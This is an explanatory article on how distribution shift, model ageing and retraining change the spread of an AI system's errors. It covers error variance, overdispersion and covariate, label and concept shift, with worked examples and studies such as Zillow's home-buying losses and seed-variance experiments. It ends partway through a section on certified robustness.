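# How model updates and changing conditions alter the spread of an AI system's errors

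## What error variance and distribution shift are

Operators usually report an AI system's errors as an average, such as the share of wrong answers or the typical distance between a forecast and the outcome. Error variance measures how widely the errors are spread, which the average doesn't show. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Either a distribution shift or a model update can change the spread of errors without changing the average.

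Suppose two forecasters predict the next day's temperature. The first is wrong by 2 degrees every day, too warm as often as too cold. The second is exactly right four days out of five and wrong by 10 degrees on the fifth, also too warm as often as too cold. Over a long run, both have an average error of zero, and both miss by an average of 2 degrees, ignoring direction. These averages hide a difference that matters to a gardener deciding whether to cover seedlings against frost. A safety margin of 2 degrees is enough with the first forecaster, but the second requires a margin of 10 degrees.

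The same holds for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails on particular, known tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails equally often at random. Users of the predictable agent can give those tasks to a person, while users of the random one have to check everything it does.

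### Error, bias and variance

Write e for the error on one case: the system's output minus the correct answer. The bias is the mean error, E[e], where E stands for "the average of". The error variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that mean:

Var(e) = E[(e − E[e])²]

The variance is 4 for the steady forecaster and 20 for the erratic one, because one day in five contributes 100 and the others contribute 0. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in degrees again, and is 2 for the steady forecaster and about 4.5 for the erratic one.

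A common score for forecasts is the mean squared error, E[e²], and it mixes bias with variance. Write b for the bias and split each error into b + (e − b). Squaring gives b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)². The middle term averages to zero, because e − b does, and what remains is

E[e²] = Var(e) + b²

A forecaster who is 3 degrees too warm every day has a mean squared error of 9. All of it is bias, so subtracting 3 from each forecast removes the error. If the forecaster is instead equally likely to be 3 degrees too warm or too cold each day, the mean squared error is still 9, but all of it is variance, and no fixed correction helps. An update that turned the bias into variance, or the reverse, would therefore leave the mean squared error unchanged.

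Statisticians call errors homoscedastic when their variance is constant, and heteroscedastic when it differs between inputs, groups, periods or model versions. For example, a forecaster's errors are heteroscedastic if their variance is 1 in summer and 9 in winter, even if the forecaster has zero bias in both seasons.

Many standard methods assume constant variance. One is linear regression, which fits a straight line by minimizing the squared errors. Suppose an analyst relates delivery time to distance, and delivery times vary more for long trips than for short ones. The estimated slope is still unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. But the usual formula for its standard error, which estimates how much the slope would vary from sample to sample, pools all the scatter into one number and so gives the wrong result. The standard error is too small when the noisy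 cases lie at the far ends of the range, where they affect the line most, and too large when they lie in the middle. This error carries over to significance tests. Econometricians usually deal with it by using standard errors that allow for unequal variance, of a kind Halbert White proposed in 1980. Tests can also detect unequal variance directly, and the discussion of tracking covers them later.

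Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) show in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that prediction intervals can be too wide for some cases and too narrow for others even when the predictions have no bias, which is a problem for someone relying on a single prediction. This happens when a feature of a case affects the scatter of the answers but not their average. One of their examples is the identity of the annotators who supplied the correct answers in the training data, since some annotators are more reliable than others. Ordinary training would not select such a feature, because it does not improve the average prediction.

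### The law of total variance

Let z be any way of sorting cases into groups: by type of input, by week, by model version. The law of total variance splits the overall error variance in two:

Var(e) = E[Var(e|z)] + Var(E[e|z])

The bar means "given". The first term is the average scatter inside the groups, and the second is the scatter of the group means around the overall mean.

Two invented cases show why the split matters. The seasonal forecaster above, with equal numbers of summer and winter days, has an average within-season variance of (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and no difference between its seasonal means, so its total variance is 5. In the second case, a company sends half its traffic to an old model version with a mean error of +2 and half to a new one with a mean error of −2, each with variance 1. The variance is 1 within versions and 4 between them, so the total is again 5. The overall mean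 error is zero in both cases. The company can remove the between-version variance by correcting each version's output by a constant, while the forecaster's winter users can only allow wider margins.

The split also depends on which variables the company records. If its logs omit the model version, the 4 points of variance between versions look like noise. Gruber and colleagues apply the law to unrecorded variables and conclude that what counts as irreducible chance depends on the available data. For example, a die roll looks random to a spectator, but someone who had measured the die's starting position and every rotation could predict the result.

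Researchers who test language models use the same law. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), z is the test question. The within-question term, "prediction noise", comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. The between-question term, "data noise", comes from some questions being harder than others.

### Yes-or-no errors and overdispersion

Outputs are often either right or wrong. If e is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the mean of e is the error rate p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, E[e²] is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). This is 0.0475 at an error rate of 5% and 0.09 at 10%. Because the variance depends only on the error rate, two groups with different error rates on the same side of 50% have different variances, which makes them heteroscedastic, and calculating those variances adds nothing to a comparison of their rates.

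The thing that can change separately is how much the rate varies between days, users or versions. Write p(z) for the rate in group z. The law of total variance then gives

E[p(z)(1 − p(z))] + Var(p(z)) = p(1 − p)

whatever the individual rates are. As the groups drift apart the second term grows, and the first shrinks by exactly the same amount. A single pool of right and wrong outcomes therefore looks the same whether the rate is constant or swings wildly. Only an analyst who groups the outcomes can see the difference.

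Rabanser and colleagues measured "outcome consistency" within each task. They ran each task five times, calculated the share of successes s, and averaged (2s − 1)², which equals 1 − 4s(1 − s), across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task would score close to 0 over many runs, even though both have 50% accuracy. All 15 models they tested had low outcome consistency. This result describes the spread of outcomes and not just their average, but it compares runs of the same model and does not track a deployed system over time.

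Grouping by day gives the formula on which much monitoring rests. Suppose a system handles n cases a day, and the day's error rate P varies from day to day with mean p and variance T. On a day with rate P, if errors occur independently, the count of errors has the binomial variance nP(1 − P). The law of total variance adds the average of that quantity to the variance of the daily expected count nP:

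Var(count) = n(p − p² − T) + n²T = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)T

The first part is what a constant rate would produce. The second is the excess, and statisticians call counts with such an excess overdispersed. With 1,000 cases a day and a mean error rate of 5%, the system averages 50 errors a day. At a constant rate the standard deviation is about 7, so most days bring between 36 and 64 errors. If the daily rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (T = 0.0004), the long-run average stays the same, but the standard deviation of the count rises to about 21 and the usual range widens to between about 8 and 92.

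The excess vanishes when n = 1, because a single case cannot show that a rate varies. More cases per day do not average it away either. The day's observed error rate is the count divided by n, and its variance approaches T as n grows, so adding cases per day soon stops helping, though adding days still does. A steady mixture of easy and hard cases, arriving at random, produces no overdispersion, because the excess appears only when the rate changes for many cases together.

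The same variance can be written as np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ = T/(p(1 − p)) is the correlation between two errors on the same day. Survey statisticians call the bracketed factor the design effect. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it with runs grouped by problem instead of by day. They tested 16 language models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of problems gave the same result on all five runs, and the median correlation was 0.74. Treating all the runs as independent would make error bars about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct error bars, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to rank.

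A larger discrepancy appears in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which concerns repeated judgements by language models. It compares a binomial model with a beta-binomial one, in which the underlying rate varies between items according to a beta distribution. On one test set, VerifyBench, the binomial intervals were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial ones. They were also misleading, because the binomial model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings when checked against human labels. The beta-binomial model, which allows for overdispersion, did better but still underestimated it in 26.

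### Other words for the same thing

Few papers on AI use the word "heteroscedasticity". They refer instead to noise, variability, consistency or unpredictability, terms whose meanings only partly overlap. "Predictability" is the easiest to misread. Rabanser and colleagues use it for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, so an agent with scattered failures can still be predictable if it flags them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same terms and recommends splitting variance into components to check whether one agent is better than another or only suits certain tasks.

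*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. In the paper's experiments, this share was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer, which is evidence that the mix of bias and variance differs between inputs. But the share can rise while total error falls, so it does not by itself measure how much variance users encounter.

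In machine learning textbooks, "variance" also means how much a model's prediction for one input would change if developers retrained it on a different sample of data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and resample its answers, and in some tests they also vary the worked examples in its prompt. The two kinds of variance are calculated similarly, but a low value for one doesn't guarantee a low value for the other.

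### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

A distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs x and their correct answers y in use differs from the one in the data used to build or test the system. Researchers classify shifts by which part of this distribution stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

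Under label shift, the frequency of each correct answer changes, but cases with a given answer look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector built in August from X-rays of patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but more patients have it. Assuming label shift suits problems where the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

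Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so the same input calls for a different answer. For example, the same flat sells for a different price after interest rates rise. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites hospital census models during the COVID-19 pandemic, when admissions moved sharply towards higher-risk patients. This example also involves a change in the mix of patients, so it is not purely concept drift.

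The categories overlap in theory too. Suppose 80% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 0.1% of people have pneumonia, someone with a cough has about a 0.8% chance of having it. If 5% have pneumonia, that chance rises to about 30%. This is label shift, but it also changes the probability of the label given the input, so it literally fits the definition of concept drift. Label shift has a separate name because the change follows from the new base rate and can be corrected by estimating that rate. Covariate shift and label shift can also hold together when the input fully determines the answer, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

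Authors use these terms differently. According to Gruber and colleagues, some use "concept drift" for any change in the joint pattern. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, which Lipton and colleagues assume does not happen. Official records may also lack categories that match these terms. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found that the categories US regulators use for device malfunctions fit neither covariate shift nor concept drift well.

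Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift are all defined by changes in the data, and these need not alter a system's errors. For example, a camera system that works equally well by day and night will not err more often if it starts receiving more night images. For an unchanged model, the law of total variance shows how each shift could affect the spread of errors. Covariate shift changes how often each type of input appears, but not the mean or variance of the errors on a given input. Label shift likewise changes how often each correct answer appears, but not the mean or variance of the errors among cases with that answer. Concept drift can change the mean and variance of the errors on a given input, even if the inputs stay the same.

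## How a changing environment alters the errors of an unchanged model

If a company doesn't change a model's parameters or serving system, the model keeps treating a given input the same way. Language models often choose their outputs partly at random, but the probabilities of those outputs stay fixed. The errors can then change only if the inputs or the correct answers change.

### The mix of easy and hard cases

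Take a system whose errors average zero on every type of case. On routine cases the standard deviation of the errors is 1, and on hard cases it is 4. If 5% of cases are hard, the error variance is

0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 4² = 1.75

If the hard share rises to 20%, it becomes

0.80 × 1² + 0.20 × 4² = 4.0

The variance has more than doubled, although the mean error is still zero and the system handles each type of case exactly as well as before. Hard cases now account for 80% of the variance, up from 46%.

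The extra variance matters most for large errors. If errors on each type of case are normally distributed, errors larger than 6 come almost entirely from hard cases, and the shift raises their frequency from about 1 in 150 cases to 1 in 37. A safety margin of 2.65, which is two standard deviations before the shift, would cover 97% of cases before it and 89% after.

An operator who tracks the mean squared error would see it rise from 1.75 to 4.0, but a model that had become worse on every type of case could produce the same rise. To distinguish the two causes, the operator has to sort the cases by type and compare the errors within each type.

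In a yes-or-no task, a single shift toward harder cases raises the average error rate. Suppose the model errs on 2% of routine cases and 30% of hard ones. If the share of hard cases rises from 5% to 20%, the overall error rate rises from 3.4% to 7.6%. The daily error counts would become overdispersed only if the mix kept changing, for example if the hard share switched between 5% and 20% from one day to the next.

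*A Machine Learning Approach for Estimating Person Counts Using Anonymous WiFi Data* gives a small example with real data, from models that estimated how many people were in a university library. Over four test months, the weekly average size of the error stayed around 8 to 10 people, with isolated peaks and no upward trend. XGBoost was the least robust of the models, particularly in busier weeks, so the size of its errors depended on how full the library was rather than on the model's age. The weekly average ignores the direction of errors and does not separate bias from variance.

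### Inputs far from the training data

Suppose a straight-line model is right at the centre of its training data, but its slope is too steep by 0.1. An input x units from the centre then gets an extra error of 0.1x. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 10, the faulty slope adds 0.1² × 10² = 1 to the error variance. If the inputs later spread out to a standard deviation of 30 around the same centre, the same slope adds 9. The mean error stays at zero because outputs are too high on one side of the centre and too low on the other.

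If the inputs keep their standard deviation of 10 but all move up by 30 units, the slope still adds only 1 to the variance, but it produces a bias of 3. The same flaw in the model can therefore show up as variance or as bias, depending on where the new inputs lie.

The effect of a changing environment also depends on the type of model. A linear model extends its line beyond the range of its training data. A random forest, which predicts by averaging answers from its training data, cannot output a number higher than the highest answer it was trained on. If it was trained on a year in which a share traded between $50 and $80, it will never forecast $120. When the inputs shift, one model can therefore stay accurate while another fails on the same cases. Input-drift alarms, which a later section covers, detect the shift but don't measure its effect on a particular model.

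### Relations that change for some groups

Concept drift can affect some groups and not others. Suppose a model's errors average zero in every group, and then the correct answers fall by d in groups that make up a share w of the cases. The model's outputs for those groups are now too high by d on average. The overall bias becomes wd, and the variance between groups rises by w(1 − w)d². If 10% of cases are affected and d = 5, the bias is 0.5 and the variance rises by 2.25, which is nine-tenths of the 2.5 increase in mean squared error. If the correct answers instead rise by 2 for half of the cases and fall by 2 for the other half, the mean error stays at zero and the variance rises by 4.

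*Emerging algorithmic bias*, the largest recent study of this kind, used records of 1.74 million operations in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Its researchers trained random forests on data from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days of surgery, then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, separately by race and sex. The gaps in performance between groups drifted over time, even when the models were not updated.

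Those gaps are differences between group averages, so they correspond to the between-group part of the law of total variance. They are evidence that the distribution of errors across patients changed, not only the overall level. They don't establish the cause. Surgical outcomes may have changed for some groups, or the mix of patients within a group may have changed while the relation between patient characteristics and outcomes stayed the same.

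### Outcomes that become noisier

Sometimes the average relation holds, and outcomes simply scatter more widely around it. Even a model that always outputs the exact expected value then makes larger errors. Economists have a standard description of this, which Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, introduced under the name ARCH. Write y_t for the forecast error in period t, and h_t for its variance given everything known beforehand. The simplest version is

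y_t = ε_t√h_t

h_t = α₀ + α₁y²_{t−1}

Here ε_t is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, α₀ is a positive constant, and α₁ sets how strongly the previous squared error affects the current variance.

With α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 0.5, a perfect forecast today gives a variance of 1 tomorrow, while an error of 4 gives a variance of 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 9. After that, the expected variance falls to 5.5, then 3.75, and continues towards its long-run level, V. Averaging both sides of the second equation gives V = α₀ + α₁V, so V = α₀/(1 − α₁), which is 2 in this example. The formula requires α₁ to be below 1, since otherwise the variance is infinite.

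The mean error is zero in every period, and the errors are uncorrelated. Yesterday's error helps to predict the size of today's but not its direction. Very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution with the same variance. One measure of this is the average fourth power of the errors divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 in this example.

Economic forecasters had noticed that large errors tended to follow large errors, and small errors tended to follow small ones, so Engle tested whether the squared errors of a regression were correlated over time. In British inflation data the correlation was statistically significant, and the estimated variance rose substantially during the 1970s. The spread of errors around a single equation therefore changed, although Engle fitted the equation to the period in hindsight and nobody was relying on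 it to make forecasts.

An ARCH process has a constant long-run variance, so when applied to an AI system's errors it describes temporary periods of high variance, not a permanent increase. Engle also warned that an apparent ARCH effect may be a sign of an omitted variable or a change in the underlying structure, in which case finding the cause is better than modelling the variance. The inflation result alone can't rule out either possibility.

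### Zillow's exit from home buying

The US property website Zillow bought, renovated and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Chief executive Rich Barton explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected further losses of $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter.

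On the investor call recorded by Zillow Group (2021), Barton said the business had to forecast prices three to six months ahead and aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Instead, its margin per home went from a profit of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Its forecasts had missed in both directions. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) also quoted Barton as calling the observed error rate "far more volatile" than the company had thought possible.

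At the midpoint of the expected range, the two quarterly margins have a simple average of about −0.1%, well inside the target. This leaves out the third quarter and the number of homes sold, but it shows how an average could have looked fine while the business was in trouble.

The finance chief, Allen Parker, said that the forecasts had not kept up with rapid price growth early in the year, and that the growth then slowed sharply. Much of the error was therefore shared by many homes. Such an error looks like bias within a single quarter and like variance over several. Buying more homes would not have averaged it away, for the same reason that more cases per day do not remove overdispersion. Barton similarly said that the business needed to be far larger to be consistently profitable, and that at that size a bad forecast could put the whole company at risk.

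However, this is not a clean case of an unchanged model. According to a court's summary of the shareholders' complaint, reprinted in Zillow Group's (2026) petition to the US Supreme Court, purchasing managers had raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to win more homes. Zillow had also launched a new version of its valuation model, and a renovation backlog made it hold homes for longer. The margins reflect all of this as well as forecasting error, and they do not measure error variance. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Zillow agreed in October 2026 to settle the suit without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval.

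### Measuring spread against a model's age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled experiment, one of the early direct studies of how the spread of a model's performance changes with its age, which the paper defines as the time since the model was last trained.

They used 32 datasets: delays at 15 US airports, prices of 11 shares, examination delays at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested four types of model on each dataset (a penalized linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network), for a total of 128 pairs of model and dataset. They left out datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, and required each model to start out reasonably accurate, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

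For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random launch date t₀, trained the model on the year of data before it, and measured the mean squared error (MSE) on test data from that time. It then measured the error again on data from a later date t₁, without retraining. The result was the relative error

E_rel = MSE(t₁)/MSE(t₀)

A value of 2 means the mean squared error has doubled since launch. The researchers plotted these values against the model's age and drew running lines for the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile.

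"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" reported degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of models and datasets it tested. In some pairs the error grew gradually, while in others it rose sharply after a long stable period. One neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, and training on three months of weather data instead of a full year made those swings stronger.

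In the pattern most relevant to spread, called "increasing unpredictability", the median relative error stayed fairly low while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened. A typical old model still performed about as well as when it was new, but it became harder to predict whether a particular model would.

The 91% figure covers every kind of degradation, not only widening gaps. Vela and colleagues do not report how many pairs showed a widening gap or give a numerical threshold for degradation.

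Each simulation gives one number, an average over many predictions, so the percentiles describe differences between deployments launched at different times. That spread is useful to someone deciding how long to leave a model in place, but it doesn't show how much errors vary within a deployment, which is what an individual user would experience. The gap between percentiles can be wide even when the errors inside each deployment are steady. Each point is also a ratio of mean squared errors, so it combines bias and variance.

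The ratio can also mislead when a model never ages. Suppose the outcomes alternate between long calm periods, in which the model's mean squared error is 1, and equally long turbulent ones, in which it is 4. Just after launch, both measurements usually fall in the same period, so the ratio is close to 1. Much later, the periods they fall in are unrelated, so half of the simulations give a ratio of 1, a quarter give 4 and a quarter give 0.25. The median has stayed at 1 and the spread has widened, only because of noise in the outcomes. If turbulence followed the seasons, the ratio would also return to 1 after a year, producing an annual rhythm. Plotting the two errors separately would help to distinguish this from real ageing.

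The number of simulations also overstates the amount of evidence. The Basel weather data cover about ten years, enough for only about ten separate training years. The 20,000 simulations reuse overlapping stretches of those years, so one unusual year can affect thousands of them.

### Whether drift explains ageing

Vela and colleagues argue that data drift alone cannot explain their results, and that ageing is a separate phenomenon whose causes lie in the models. Their best evidence is that one model fails on the same dataset where another does not. They add that random launch dates minimize the effect of drift.

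The contrast shows that knowing the drift is not enough to predict how much a model will degrade. A simpler reading than ageing without drift is that drift and the type of model act together. When prices rise, for example, a random forest cannot forecast a price above its training range. If the joint distribution of inputs and answers stayed exactly the same, a frozen model's expected error would also stay the same, whatever its type. Choosing launch dates at random does not remove drift. If prices rise by 5% a year, every two-year-old model faces prices about 10% higher than at its launch, whenever it was launched.

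*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical systems degrade, also uses "AI aging" in that sense and attributes it to shifts in the underlying data. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* tested the link between data shifts and performance more directly. It grouped years of hospital records by how similar their inputs were and separately by how well random forests performed. The inputs split into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and recall, the share of true cases that the models caught, split into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The match between the groupings was statistically significant for every performance measure. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that change gradually over a decade will tend to split into an early group and a late one. The study also measured average performance in each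 period, not spread.

Víquez Segura (2023), in *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, adapted the experiment to weekly avocado sales in the US and taxi demand in New York. The thesis used four similar families of model, ran 3,000 simulations for each test, and kept only models with a good initial fit. It again found that models degraded in different ways depending on their type, and regular retraining only partly helped. As in the original experiment, each simulation yields an average error, so any spread is between deployments.

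### Longer studies and language models

Some models lose little accuracy as their training data ages. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. They scored the mortality predictions by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, the one trained on 2017 data scored 0.878, and the best, trained on 2013 data, scored 0.881.

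This is better evidence that old data stays useful than that a deployed model's performance stays stable. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that testing models of different ages on one fixed period cannot show deterioration over time, which requires testing the same model on successive periods. A model from 2008 could have done very badly on cases from 2012 and still done well on cases from 2018.

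A model that declines slowly can still perform poorly. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared ways of training clinical models to withstand drift. Of these, Maximin declined the slowest, losing only 1.77% of its performance over eight years, but it also had the lowest worst-case score. Vela's ratio has the same limitation, because E_rel can stay at 1 for a model whose errors were large from the start. Both the clinical comparison and the Hong Kong study measure how well models rank patients on average, so neither shows whether errors became more scattered.

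The evidence on language models has a similar gap. *Mind the Gap* (2021) trained language models on equal amounts of text from earlier and earlier periods, then tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the words that actually appear, rose steadily as the training text got older. This experiment is open to the same objection because its test period was fixed, but the paper also moved the test period back one year at a time and found similar declines in performance for each period.

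*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) instead tracked how accurately models predicted events over successive periods. The accuracy of earlier models declined significantly, and proprietary models tended to start more accurate than open ones but decline more. Perplexity and accuracy are both averages, so a model that became slightly worse on all text could have the same perplexity as one that failed badly on a few new topics and was otherwise unchanged. Accuracy on future events can also fall because the mix of cases changes and later questions are harder.

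An unchanged model can still behave differently over time when it runs in an AI agent, because many agents store notes from one session and read them in the next. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) presents AgingBench, a test of agents over long simulated histories, and finds that reliability can fall while the model's parameters stay frozen. As the stored memory changes, the model receives different inputs even when the user makes the same request. The benchmark sorts the causes into compression, interference, revision and maintenance of the memory. The decline is hard for users to notice because wrong replies can still be well formed. The result shows a decline in reliability but does not isolate a change in variance.

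Outside researchers often can't hold a commercial language model fixed. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) had two AI tools classify the same 12 mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks apart. Google's Gemini got 7 right each time, but three tasks went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. With so few tasks, ordinary variation between runs could account for some of this. Google had also replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash between the two dates, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of the model change. The other tool, Coteach, became less accurate, but its maker does not publish version information, and the researchers could not tell whether an update was responsible.

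## How retraining and replacing a model alter its errors

Retraining or replacing a model can change an AI system's errors even if the inputs, the correct answers and the serving system stay the same. Updates often change the serving system too, as a later section describes.

### The deviation of a single version

Training involves chance. Developers usually start from random parameters, present the training data in a random order, and use one sample of data out of the many they could have collected. Imagine that they repeated the whole process many times. For an input x, write m(x) for the average prediction over all these training runs, and f_v(x) for the prediction of version v. Then

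f_v(x) = m(x) + d_v(x)

where d_v(x) is the version's own deviation, which averages zero over the runs.

Write the correct answer as y = g(x) + u, where g(x) is the average correct answer for that input and u is noise with mean zero. The error is then (m(x) − g(x)) + d_v(x) − u. Squaring it and averaging over training runs and outcomes removes the cross terms, because d_v(x) and u each average zero and are independent of each other. What remains is

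E[(f_v(x) − y)²] = (m(x) − g(x))² + Var(d_v(x)) + Var(u)

With a shared bias of 1, a deviation variance of 2 and a noise variance of 4, the expected squared error is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Gruber and colleagues call the noise term aleatoric uncertainty and everything else epistemic. The deviation is part of the epistemic uncertainty, which a developer can in principle reduce.

Users work with one version at a time, so its deviation does not average out for them. If the deviation is the same for every input, the version's outputs are consistently too high or too low. This error is bias while that version is in service, but it counts as variance across a series of versions. If the deviation differs between inputs and averages zero across them, the mean error does not change, but the errors spread more widely.

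Replacing a model version with another from the same training process leaves the expected squared error at 7. But if the two versions' deviations are independent, the average squared difference between the old and new outputs is twice the deviation variance, or 4. Individual users can therefore see large changes after an update that leaves overall performance unchanged.

### Training windows and objectives

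If the environment does not change, newer data are no more informative than older data, so only the amount of data matters. Suppose a model predicts the average of the last n outcomes. If the outcomes have a variance of 100, the variance of its prediction is 100/n. Shortening the window from 50 outcomes to 10 raises this variance from 2 to 10 and the expected squared error from 102 to 110.

A short window helps when the environment changes. If the outcome rises by 1 each period, an average of the last 50 outcomes lags 25.5 behind the next one, and an average of the last 10 lags 5.5 behind. The expected squared errors become about 752 and 140, respectively. The short window has much less bias but somewhat more variance, so a team that switched to it and reported only the total squared error would miss that its errors had become more scattered around their mean.

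Changing the training objective can also change the spread of errors. Suppose one type of delivery arrives on time 80% of the time and 10 minutes late otherwise. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the mean delay, 2 minutes, while one trained to minimize absolute error predicts the median, 0 minutes. If these deliveries make up half the traffic and the errors on the other half still average zero, switching from squared to absolute error creates an overall bias of −1 minute and adds 1 to the variance between delivery types.

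### Random seeds and average accuracy

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) argued that differences between seeds matter less than they appear to. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run was 1.4 points more accurate than the worst.

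Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half to check whether the highest-scoring seeds had produced better models. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage came almost entirely from the particular images in the test set.

The explanation is that the networks made nearly independent errors. Write ε_i for the share of runs that misclassify image i. If an error on one image says nothing about errors on the others, the variance of the test-set error rate over n images is

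(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences between versions, just as excess variation in daily error counts reflects a changing daily rate. Jordan used this excess to estimate that accuracy on unlimited new images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points across versions.

This is good evidence that retraining barely changes average accuracy in such cases, but individual users' results can still change. About 36% of the networks correctly classified one of the images that Jordan examined, so a user who submitted it could easily get a different answer after an update. The deviations are large on some inputs but cancel out over the whole test set.

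Jordan also found exceptions. After much shorter training, the estimated standard deviation on new images was 0.52 points. It was 2.08 points when BERT-large, an early language model, was adapted to a new task, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, distribution shift raised the standard deviation from 0.034 points on ordinary photographs to 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan could not explain why shift has this effect, but work on underspecification offers a possible reason.

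### Underspecification

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the correct answer is x₁. Any model of the form

f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

is then perfect on the training and test data. Now suppose that in use x₂ departs from x₁ by a random amount with mean zero and variance 4. The error variance becomes 4(1 − a)², which is 0 if a = 1, 1 if a = 0.5 and 4 if a = 0. The mean error is zero in every case. No test on the original data could have shown which version the developer had.

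In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and tested them on ordinary and corrupted images. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted which copies would be most accurate on corrupted images.

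Pairs of copies gave different answers for 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings. Accuracy also fell, from 76% to 26%, so disagreement rose roughly in proportion to errors and was about two-thirds of the error rate on both sets. The spread in accuracy among the copies is stronger evidence that they differ more on ObjectNet. On that set, but not on ImageNet, the spread was larger than the researchers would expect if errors fell at random among the copies.

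D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies, differing only in the seed for the last stage of training, varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, was nearly identical for two of the copies on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A hospital that changed both its camera and its model version could see an effect that neither change would have produced alone.

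These results show that an update can unexpectedly change a model's performance under distribution shift. As in the ageing experiment by Vela and colleagues, the spread is between models rather than within a single model.

### Certified robustness across seeds

Some properties vary far more between seeds than accuracy does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured the share of images for which a program could prove that no change below a given size would alter the model's answer. They trained ten models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in images of Mars. They tried to verify each model on 100 images, allowing up to five minutes per proof.

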